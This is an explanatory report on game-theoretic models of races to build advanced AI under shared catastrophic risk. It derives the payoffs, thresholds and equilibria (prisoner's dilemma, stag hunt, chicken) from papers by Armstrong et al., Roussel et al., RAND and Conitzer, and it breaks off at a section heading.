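# When a race that risks a shared catastrophe has a safe equilibrium

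## Players, prize, precaution and shared loss

In a race with a shared catastrophe, each competitor can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but a failure of precaution harms every competitor, including the winner. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the recent literature is about the race to build very advanced artificial intelligence, where the competitors are companies or states and the feared catastrophe is a system that nobody can control, but the structure is more general. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives accidental escalation of a crisis and uncontrolled spread of the technology as examples of shared risks from hasty deployment.

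Critics of a halt to the development of superintelligence argue that the race will continue because each state gains by carrying on, even though everyone might be better off if all stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that whether a self-interested competitor would hold back depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with the gains from winning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each slow down or speed up. It opens with a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, to slow AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

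In the simplest version of the game, a single number expresses how bad the catastrophe is compared with the gains.

### The rules

Two players, A and B, compete for one prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. Each player chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if that player wins.

Taking precautions slows a player down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the model on which most later work builds, gives each team a score equal to its ability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. Ability ranges from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, talent and resources decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but when μ is small, a weak team that skips its safety work can overtake a strong one that does not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and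 Trager, 2023) has the same trade-off. Its players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In both models, a player that takes more precaution while its rival changes nothing is less likely to win.

The last rule is that the loss is shared, which many models of AI races don't assume. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses, only the winner risks losing everything it has earned, and a company that ends behind keeps its earnings however recklessly it behaved. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a disaster wipes out the benefits of only those who took risks. A careful loser in either game therefore has nothing to fear from a reckless winner, but it would have a great deal to fear if the loss were shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic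 Risk* (2025) includes the catastrophe in the payoffs of "winner and loser alike", and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also assumes a disaster that affects all states.

The shared loss gives each player a reason to take care, because a player that cuts corners will suffer if its own system fails. But it can also encourage cutting corners, since taking care makes a rival more likely to win, and the careful player can still suffer if the rival's system fails.

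Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the 2013 model doesn't require the end of the world, only a disaster that harms all the firms equally, such as an accident that leads governments to ban the technology outright.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Roussel and colleagues assign a value to each of the three ways the race can end for a player. A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the player gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at *W* = 0 it does not matter who wins. Catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* is its severity.

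Since nobody knows in advance which ending will come, a player has to compare gambles. The standard method is expected utility: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Write *p* for the probability that A wins, and *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> for the two levels of precaution. A's expected utility is then

$$EU_A = p\,[\,s_A-(1-s_A)C\,]+(1-p)\,[\,s_B(1-W)-(1-s_B)C\,].$$

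The first bracket covers the races A wins, some safely and some not. The second covers the races B wins.

Roussel and colleagues give each player only two options. It can pause, which means full precaution (*s* = 1), or race, which means *s* = 0.85 and so a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They defend the 15% by citing surveys in which between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% likelihood of very bad outcomes. The surveys don't support 15% over 10% or 25%, so the figure is best treated as an illustration. If the players are equally capable, each wins half the time when both make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer is more likely to win, by an amount that depends on how much luck there is in the contest. At the lower of the two luck settings that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formula gives the racer a 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, probability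 of winning.

With *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, a safe victory is worth 1, losing to the rival 0 and catastrophe −1. If A races and B pauses, A wins 82% of the time. Each win is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70 on average and each defeat is worth 0, so A expects 0.82 × 0.70, or about 0.57. The table gives the payoffs for all four combinations, with A's first (own calculation from the formula above).

| | B pauses | B races |
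|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A best reply is the action that serves a player best given what its rival does. Reading down a column gives A's best reply to one of B's actions. If B pauses, A gets 0.50 from pausing and 0.57 from racing. If B races, A gets 0.06 from pausing and 0.28 from racing. A's best reply is therefore to race in both cases, and B faces the same numbers. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of actions in which each is a best reply to the others, so that no player gains by changing its own action alone. The only equilibrium here is for both to race, which gives each player 0.28, whereas a joint pause would give each 0.50. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

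A game can also have several equilibria. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players will reach or guarantee that they will like the outcome.

Suppose the severity *C* rises from 1 to 9 and everything else in the example stays the same. Against a rival that pauses, A now gets 0.50 from pausing and −0.41 from racing. Against a rival that races, A gets −0.921 from pausing and −0.925 from racing, which is nearly a tie. Pausing is the best reply either way, and the only equilibrium is a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues derive thresholds for *C* at which such switches happen.

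### One number for severity

The values 1, 1 − *W* and −*C* contain two free quantities, *W* and *C*, but only one of them can affect anyone's choices because of what utility numbers mean.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with three holiday destinations. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. A lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam can measure where Bangkok lies between them. Its position is the chance of Cardiff at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, because adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, never changes which of two gambles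 has the higher expected utility. The top and bottom values are arbitrary, so with three outcomes only the relative position of the middle one is left to measure.

So take the race payoffs, add *C* to each, and divide by 1 + *C*:

- a safe win: (1 + *C*)/(1 + *C*) = 1
- a rival's safe win: (1 − *W* + *C*)/(1 + *C*) = 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*)
- catastrophe: (−*C* + *C*)/(1 + *C*) = 0

If *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*), the three values are 1, 1 − *e* and 0. Armstrong and colleagues chose the same payoffs in 2013 and called *e* "enmity". It is the gap between winning and a rival's win, divided by the gap between winning and catastrophe. "Stakes ratio" describes it better, since a worse catastrophe can lower *e* from 0.5 to 0.1 without the players disliking each other any less.

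Suppose a player is certain that its rival is about to win safely, but can instead take a gamble that ends in either its own safe win or catastrophe. The stakes ratio *e* is the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept. At *e* = 0.5 it would accept up to a 50% chance, and at *e* = 0.1 up to 10%. Bova and colleagues interpret *e* as how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster, so at *e* = 0.4 a rival's victory is 40% as bad.

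The same two steps work on the whole expected-utility formula, and most of it cancels:

$$\frac{EU_A+C}{1+C}=p\,s_A+(1-p)\,s_B\,(1-e).$$

What is left is the chance that A wins safely, plus the chance that B wins safely discounted by *e*. Neither *W* nor *C* appears on its own. On this scale the table above, where *W* = 1 and *C* = 1 and so *e* = 0.5, looks like this (own calculation):

| | B pauses | B races |
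|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.53, 0.79 |
| **A races** | 0.79, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.64 |

Every number has moved, every best reply is the same, and so is the equilibrium.

This bears on a claim by Roussel and colleagues. They say that they depart from the 2013 model by letting *C* exceed 1, so that losing control of the technology can be worse than winning is good. Without this, they argue, a model would treat catastrophe as at most as bad as living under a victorious rival. The 2013 scale has it the other way round. Its range for *e* runs from 0 to 1, and at the very top, *e* = 1, a rival's victory is just as bad as catastrophe. At every lower value catastrophe is worse, and there is no limit to how much worse, because *e* can get as close to 0 as one likes. Some conversions (own calculation):

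| Winner's advantage *W* | Severity *C* | Stakes ratio *e* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 |

Any pair with *C* above 1 gives *e* below 0.5, since *W* is never more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues' model already included that region, but the graphs in their report show only *e* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, which may be why it is easy to miss. The rows that share a value of *e* also show that whether *C* is above 1 does not by itself describe a player's preferences, because a player with *W* = 0.5 and *C* = 0 behaves exactly like one with *W* = 1 and *C* = 1.

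Roussel and colleagues change the set of actions and the rule for turning precaution into odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues let each team pick any level of precaution between 0 and 1, and solve for the level at which no team gains by reducing its precaution slightly. Roussel and colleagues offer two options, arguing that governments decide to pause or to race and do not fine-tune. If the 2026 model has equilibria that the 2013 model lacks, these two changes must explain them, because the payoffs are the same.

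Neither paper deals with a player who would prefer catastrophe to the rival's victory. That preference requires *e* above 1, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues mention but set aside. On the scale Roussel and colleagues use, it requires *W* greater than 1 + *C*, which is outside the range they allow for *W*.

A policy can change the stakes ratio without changing the catastrophe. Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, under which firms promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Take *e* = 0.4, let firms pledge half the prize, and suppose each firm values money given to those causes as much as money won by a rival. The winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.8, while the loser's stays at 0.6. Dividing both by 0.8 gives 1 and 0.75, so the stakes ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.25 (own calculation from their formula). The pledge affects decisions through this narrower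 gap between winning and losing, because the common factor of 0.8 drops out.

Outcomes that come in degrees, such as a partial victory or a disaster with survivors, complicate the analysis less than they might seem to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that any mixture of better and worse outcomes can be replaced by some single probability of a very good or a catastrophic outcome without changing the conclusions.

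### Where one number is not enough

The reduction depends on there being three outcomes and nothing else that the players care about.

The most common extra factor is money. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the winner of a safe race gets 1, the losers get 0 and each player loses *d* in a disaster, so without expenses the stakes ratio would be 1/(1 + *d*). But players also pay a price *r* per unit of computing power, and rescaling the payoffs rescales this price too, so that 0.1 becomes 0.05 when *d* = 1 and 0.01 when *d* = 9 (own calculation). A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the stakes ratio and makes the same computing bill smaller relative to what is at stake. The price also affects safety, so predicting precaution in this model requires *r* as well as *e*. Jensen and colleagues find that with identical players, a higher price makes the outcome safer only if increasing computing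 for safety and performance in the same proportion would make systems less safe. This happens when systems become harder to secure as they become more powerful, and extra safety spending can't keep up.

A second complication is that nobody may build the technology. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the two players' chances of winning always add up to 1, even when both pause. A joint pause therefore ends with one side having safe superintelligence, which is an optimistic picture of a moratorium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm picks a speed from zero upwards and its technology is the sum of its past speeds, so two firms that both choose zero build nothing further. If that standstill can last, it needs its own value, *N*, which does not follow from *e*. For example, if *N* is 0.25, two players with the same stakes ratio of 0.5 can rank the standstill differently. A player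 with *W* = 1 and *C* = 1 prefers it to a rival's victory, which is worth 0 to that player. A player with *W* = 0.5 and *C* = 0 prefers the rival's victory, which is worth 0.5.

Players may also value the outcomes differently. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e* and mention different levels as a possible refinement, while Jensen and colleagues give each player its own disaster cost. Each player then needs its own stakes ratio. In the running example, let A have *e* = 0.5 and B have *e* = 0.1. A races whatever B does, and B pauses whatever A does, though it only narrowly prefers pausing when A races. In the only equilibrium, A races and B pauses, and catastrophe follows in about 12% of races (own calculation). Expected utility gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, so these values don't show that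 catastrophe hurts B more than A. B's lower *e* could equally mean that it minds A's victory less.

### Whose precaution sets the risk

In the formula for expected utility, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the winner's precaution. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption in a footnote, arguing that a team that causes a disaster first, because it took fewer precautions, has thereby won the race. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge a weakness in it, since a losing state may still go on to build the technology with whatever precautions it likes.

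Jensen and colleagues take the opposite case as their baseline. Each of their players may cause a disaster whether or not it wins, and the outcome is safe only if none of them does. They then treat winner-only risk as an alternative. The choice matters a good deal in the running example (own calculation):

| | Risk from the winner only | Independent risk from each player |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0% | 0% |
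| One races | 12% | 15% |
| Both race | 15% | 28% |

When the rival is racing, a player that switches to pausing cuts the danger from 28% to 15% if risks are independent. If only the winner's precaution counts, the switch cuts the danger from 15% to 12%, because it mostly hands the win to the rival, which is cutting corners. Winner-only risk thus makes a one-sided pause look like poor protection, and in a model that assumes it, a player will pause alone only if the catastrophe would be very severe. Later sections assume winner-only risk unless they state otherwise, which may partly explain any result in which caution against a racing rival appears hopeless.

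## Two thresholds when the choice is to be careful or to race

In the example above, racing was the better choice at a severity of 1 and pausing was better at a severity of 9, whatever the rival did. The change happens in two steps, because pausing becomes the better choice at a lower severity when the rival pauses than when the rival races.

As before, two equally capable players can each pause or race. If a racing player wins, the probability of catastrophe is *q*. A lone racer wins with probability *p*, which is more than one half. From here on, *p* has only this meaning. The rescaled payoffs are 1, 1 − *e* and 0.

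### A careful rival and a racing rival

Suppose the rival pauses. A player that also pauses gets a safe win half the time and a rival's safe win the other half, which is worth 1 − *e*/2. A player that races gets *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), which simplifies to 1 − *qp* − (1 − *p*)*e*. Pausing is at least as good when

$$e\,(p-\tfrac12)\le qp,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad e\le\frac{qp}{p-\frac12}.$$

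Against a cautious rival, racing raises a player's chance of winning by *p* − ½. This adds (*p* − ½)*e* to the player's expected payoff, where *e* is the gap between winning and losing safely, but racing also introduces a probability *qp* of catastrophe. The cooperation threshold is the severity of catastrophe at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. Above it, caution is the best reply to a cautious rival.

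Now suppose the rival races. Pausing gives (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*), and racing gives (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*/2). Pausing is at least as good when

$$e\,(1-q)(p-\tfrac12)\le q(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad e\le\frac{q(1-p)}{(1-q)(p-\frac12)}.$$

This gives the unilateral threshold, the severity above which caution is the best reply even to a rival that races.

The running example has *q* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.75, so a lone racer wins three times in four. The first condition becomes *e* ≤ 0.45 and the second *e* ≤ 0.176. Since *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*), a cut-off in *e* corresponds to a severity *C* of *W*/*e* − 1. With *W* = 1, a cautious equilibrium exists once *C* reaches 1.22 and is the only equilibrium once *C* passes 4.67. Between those values, the game has two equilibria. The figures here and below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

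The thresholds differ because racing adds only a third as much risk of catastrophe when the rival is already racing. Against a careful rival, racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 11.25%. Against a racing rival, it raises the probability from 11.25% to 15%, an increase of 3.75 points. Racing increases the chance of winning by 25 points in both cases, so it takes a much worse catastrophe to deter a player whose rival is already racing.

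At *C* = 3 and *W* = 1, inside the band, the payoffs on the original scale are as follows, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.09, 0.30 |
| **A races** | 0.30, −0.09 | −0.03, −0.03 |

If B pauses, A prefers 0.50 to 0.30 and pauses. If B races, A prefers −0.03 to −0.09 and races. Each player therefore does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both players are better off in the cautious equilibrium, but a player that pauses alone does worst.

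Below the cooperation threshold, the game is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In this model, both players are always better off pausing together than racing together, whatever the severity, because racing together leaves the odds at fifty-fifty and adds risk.

### Why the race is not a game of chicken

A race towards a shared disaster sounds like the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to keep going if the other will swerve, but to swerve if the other won't. For the AI race to have that form, racing would have to be the best reply to a careful rival and caution the best reply to a racing one. Then *e* must be above the first cut-off and below the second, which is possible only if the first cut-off is the smaller of the two. That requires

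$$p(1-q)<1-p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{1}{2-q}.$$

With *q* = 0.15, chicken requires the lone racer to win less than 54% of the time, so it is impossible at *p* = 0.75. At *p* = 1/(2 − *q*) both cut-offs equal 2, whatever *q* is, and any smaller *p* raises the first one. Chicken therefore also requires *e* above 2. This is an odd preference, since a player would have to regard its rival's victory as more than twice as great a loss, measured from its own safe win, as the catastrophe. Equal players never face a game of chicken when *e* is at most 1.

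### Unequal states: the 2026 moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues work out both thresholds for two states that may differ in capability. They summarize differences in computing power, research progress and GDP as one number, the capability gap Δ, which is 0 when the states are equally capable. If both states make the same choice, the leader's odds of winning are exp(Δ/σ) to 1, where σ measures how much luck affects the contest. This is called a logistic contest, after the S-shaped curve that turns the gap into a probability. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by exp(*q*/σ), so racing with *q* = 0.15 has the same effect as a 0.15 increase in capability.

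Their appendix has four threshold formulas, two for the leader and two for the laggard. Written in terms of ℓ, a state's own chance of losing when both states make the same choice, the four reduce to two:

$$\text{cooperation: }\;C\ge\frac{W}{q}\left(1-\exp(-q/\sigma)\right)\ell-1$$

$$\text{unilateral: }\;C\ge\frac{W(1-q)}{q}\left(\exp(q/\sigma)-1\right)\ell-1$$

The leader has a small ℓ, so a lower severity is enough to make it cautious. At parity, ℓ is one half for both states, and the formulas match those derived above. The table gives their values for the three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot, with the running example for comparison.

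| Setting, at parity | Lone racer wins | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 82% | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Running example, *W* = 1 | 75% | 1.22 | 4.67 |

More luck lowers both thresholds, because speed then has less effect on who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and conclude that this makes a pause more attractive. Their formula doesn't quite support that reading, because one of the two states always wins in it. A larger σ therefore makes the winner harder to predict but doesn't make the technology's arrival any less certain.

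Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 also lowers both thresholds, although the contest itself is unchanged. The cut-offs for the stakes ratio are 0.386 and 0.101 in both the first and third rows, but when the winner's advantage is smaller, a milder catastrophe is enough to reach them.

Once the states are unequal, four patterns are possible, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In *Preemption*, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In *Trust*, both pausing and both racing are equilibria. In *Safe Harmony*, the only equilibrium is a joint pause. In *Subversion*, the unfamiliar one, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The next table shows which world occurs as the gap grows, for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, with cases sorted by which equilibria exist.

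| Gap Δ | Leader's chance, same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |
| 0.3 | 95% | none | none | below 3.93 | above 3.93 |

At a gap of 0.2 and a severity of 2, the leader can pause and still win 62% of the time against a racing laggard. Racing would raise that to 88%, but it would also raise the risk of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%, so the leader pauses. The laggard wins only 12% of the time if it pauses too. Racing raises that to 38%, and the laggard has so little to lose that it takes the risk. Subversion therefore depends on the leader being secure enough to pause even when the laggard races, and on the laggard being so unlikely to win by pausing that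 it accepts the added risk.

The one-sided outcome first appears at a gap of about 0.134, slightly less than the 0.15 head start from racing. At that gap, a laggard racing alone wins 54% of the time, which is the same limit, 1/(2 − *q*), that chicken required between equals. So inequality can produce an outcome that equal players never reach, even if nobody prefers catastrophe to defeat.

Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption dominates near parity, where the temptation to cut corners is at its peak. That is true if it means racing is *one* equilibrium, which at parity it remains up to a severity of 8.86. But the range in which racing is the *only* equilibrium widens as the gap opens, and is widest at a gap of 0.134, where it extends to a severity of 3.10, about twice the parity figure. A modest lead makes the laggard harder to satisfy with a joint pause. It also makes the leader readier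 to pause alone, which shrinks the Trust world from above. At a gap of 0.1, Safe Harmony begins at 4.31, the leader's unilateral threshold, although the laggard's own is 13.4, because the laggard need not be willing to pause against a racing leader if the leader is certain not to race.

### How much rests on the 15%

All these figures assume a 15% risk from a racing winner. Roussel and colleagues call this number evidence-based. Their footnote gives a median forecast of around 5% for extinction and, from an older survey, a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes, and 15% lies between the two. Putting 5% and 31% into the formulas shows how much the results depend on this choice. The first pair of columns uses their contest at parity with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the second pair keeps the lone racer's chance of winning at 75%, as in the running example.

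| Risk *q* | Cooperation, their contest | Unilateral, their contest | Cooperation, *p* = 0.75 | Unilateral, *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 | 5.67 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 2.16 | 6.73 | 2.33 | 8.0 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.22 | 4.67 |
| 31% | 0.54 | 22.6 | 0.08 | 1.23 |

As racing gets riskier, the cooperation threshold falls in both versions, as expected, but the unilateral threshold falls in one and rises in the other. In the contest that Roussel and colleagues use, the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. A state that accepts a 31% risk gets a head start of 0.31 and wins 96% of the time against an otherwise equal state that pauses, so a state that pauses alone has almost no influence on what happens. Whether danger and speed do rise together like this is an empirical question that the surveys don't help answer.

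Researchers who give a probability of disaster are also averaging over whatever mixture of care and haste they expect, whereas the model uses the risk from a winner that raced and assumes no risk from one that paused. The survey figures also cover different outcomes. The 5% is for extinction, while the 31% includes much milder outcomes, so anyone who raises *q* by counting more kinds of disaster should also lower *C*.

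Even so, in every row a cautious equilibrium appears at a lower severity than the one at which the reckless equilibrium disappears. The exact widths of the four worlds are much less certain.

### The RAND model: restraint and the first-mover prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, reaches a similar split with a shorter argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives a first-mover payoff, and the other receives a smaller second-mover payoff, which represents its gains from adopting the technology later.

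If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. This happens even if the country that stayed at baseline reaches AGI first.

Write *G* for the gap between the first-mover and second-mover payoffs, and *p*, as before, for the chance that a lone accelerator comes first. Accelerating against a restrained rival gains (*p* − ½)*G* and costs *c*, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

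$$(p-\tfrac12)\,G<c.$$

When the inequality holds, Abraham and colleagues call the game a coordination game, which is the stag hunt again. When the inequality is reversed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

They sum up the condition as whether the risks outweigh the reward gap, but under the formula restraint can hold even when the risks are smaller than the gap. At *p* = 0.75, *c* needs to exceed only a quarter of the gap, and even if a lone accelerator were sure to win, it would need to exceed only half. If *c* represents a 15% chance of some loss, then at *p* = 0.75 the loss has to exceed about 1.67 times the gap.

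The RAND model has no unilateral threshold. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates lowers its chance of coming first and still bears *c* in full, so joining the race is better however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues list a possible extension in which two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one.

In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues also consider chicken, which they say could arise if the slower country were more likely to come first and either the second mover did better than the first or *c* were negative. But chicken always requires a negative *c*. The change in the odds from accelerating must be worth more than *c* against a restrained rival, yet the same change must be a loss against an accelerating rival. Both can be true only if *c* is below zero. Abraham and colleagues think chicken is unrealistic for AGI, and this requirement strengthens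 their case.

### Restraint over many rounds

A country does not choose its pace once and for all, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose in a series of rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. Call *k* the chance that a round passes without it. In each such round the countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress. Let *m* be a country's return when both are restrained, and *n* its return when it alone accelerates. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

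$$\frac{1-k}{k}\left[(p-\tfrac12)G-c\right]<m-n.$$

With *G* = 1, *p* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.05, the bracket is 0.20, and both countries would accelerate in the single-shot game. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round (*k* = 0.9), restraint becomes stable once the return from steady development exceeds the return from rushing by 0.022 per round. If the chance is one in two, the required difference rises to 0.20, because everyday returns count for less when AGI is likely to arrive sooner.

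A long wait for AGI can also work against restraint, if faster development earns more along the way. It may well do so, since newer systems attract more customers. A *c* of 0.35 is high enough for restraint in the single-shot game, but at *k* = 0.9, restraint fails if an accelerator earns just over 0.011 extra per round.

In another version the countries can respond to what has happened. Both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, an arrangement that game theorists call a grim trigger. Assume for simplicity that interim returns are the same at every pace. The condition of Abraham and colleagues then shrinks to

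$$c>(1-k)(p-\tfrac12)G.$$

In the example with *k* = 0.9, the cost needed for stable restraint drops from 0.25 to 0.025. A country that breaks away leads for one round, then races on equal terms while facing the full shared danger. The threat to accelerate in response is also believable, because accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

All of this assumes that the rival notices at once. If it takes three rounds to notice, the required cost is 0.068, and if it takes seven, the required cost is 0.13, about half the single-shot value. Abraham and colleagues therefore put much of their policy emphasis on ways for the United States and China to share information and verify each other's commitments.

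A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the same two countries in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. The two RAND papers disagree about the effect of repetition but agree that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

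### What a second racer adds to the danger

Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both be equilibria because restraint is stable when the first racer creates enough danger, while racing is stable when the second racer adds little more. In that case, a player facing a racing rival has little to gain from holding back, even if it would have joined a mutual pause.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on the forum LessWrong, covers the extreme case in which a lone builder always wins and nothing happens if nobody builds. When both players pause, each compares that standstill with building alone. The pause is therefore stable above a risk threshold that depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is, not on how bad it would be to lose the race. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as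 bad, and to 1% if doom is ninety-nine times as bad. But mutual building remains an equilibrium at every risk short of certain doom, since pausing alone only hands the other player the win. The essay's writer adds in the comments that if a loser's system can also cause the disaster, pausing can be the only equilibrium across the upper part of the risk range.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) analyzes a two-player game about recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Each player gains 1 from starting its own process and nothing from the other player's. Each process does expected damage *r* to both players.

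If the damages add up, each player's best choice doesn't depend on what the rival does. At *r* = 3/4 both players start and each ends with −1/2, worse than the 0 they would get if both abstained. At *r* = 3/2 the only equilibrium is for neither to start. Conitzer then supposes that the damages don't add up, because either every such process ends in disaster or none does. At *r* = 3/2 there are now two equilibria. Both players can abstain and get 0, or both can start and get −1/2, since a player who abstains alone gets −3/2. He compares this to a duplex that may have been built from extremely flammable materials. A tenant living alone would never light a candle, but once the neighbour has lit some, the house will burn or not regardless, so the tenant may as well enjoy candles too.

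The same contrast appears in the running example if either player's system can cause the disaster, whether or not that player wins. In the table, *W* = 1, as before.

| How the danger combines | One races | Both race | Caution is an equilibrium from | Racing is an equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's system matters | 11% | 15% | *C* = 1.22 | *C* = 4.67 |
| Each racer may cause its own accident | 15% | 28% | *C* = 0.92 | *C* = 1.17 |
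| One hidden flaw, the same in both systems | 15% | 15% | *C* = 0.92 | no limit |

In both of the last two rows, one racer alone brings a 15% risk. If accidents are separate, the range of severities with two equilibria almost disappears, and a player will pause whatever the other does, even if the loss from catastrophe is only slightly larger than the gain from winning. The reckless equilibrium exists at any severity if the racers share a flaw.

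Conitzer suspects that the right model lies between one where the companies' risks add up and one where they don't. Some dangers clearly add up, such as a security lapse, which becomes more likely if a second company is also careless. The danger from a mistaken belief that a standard training method produces controllable systems does not add up if both companies use that method.

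## How much precaution, and when it falls to zero

A laboratory can choose any level of precaution between pausing and racing, for example by deciding how many months to test before a release. Armstrong and colleagues model precaution as a continuous choice made by *n* competing teams, under the rules and payoffs given earlier. The team with the highest *c* − *s*, capability minus precaution, wins, and the winner's *s* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.

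How much precaution the teams take depends on what they know, so Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases. Reworking their algebra gives the same three formulas and disaster probabilities.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their budgets and staff but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

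All teams are then in the same position, so look for a level *s* that all of them choose, which gives each a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its precaution by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth *s* while a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the races anyway, and in those it is now ε more likely to cause a catastrophe, which costs it ε/*n*. The two are equal when

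$$s=\frac{\mu}{ne},$$

and if this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precaution.

With two teams and μ = *W* = 1, the formula becomes *s* = (1 + *C*)/2. Precaution is one half when *C* = 0 and full once *C* reaches 1. With five teams, it is full only once *C* reaches 4, because each team is less likely to be the winner whose precaution counts (own calculations).

Precaution stays above zero here as long as μ does. If a team takes almost no precaution and wins, it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so it gains almost nothing by overtaking a rival, whereas a little more care would make a catastrophe less likely in every race it wins. Precaution shrinks towards zero as μ does, which is why Armstrong and colleagues say that when capability is nearly irrelevant, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all.

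### When each team knows its own capability

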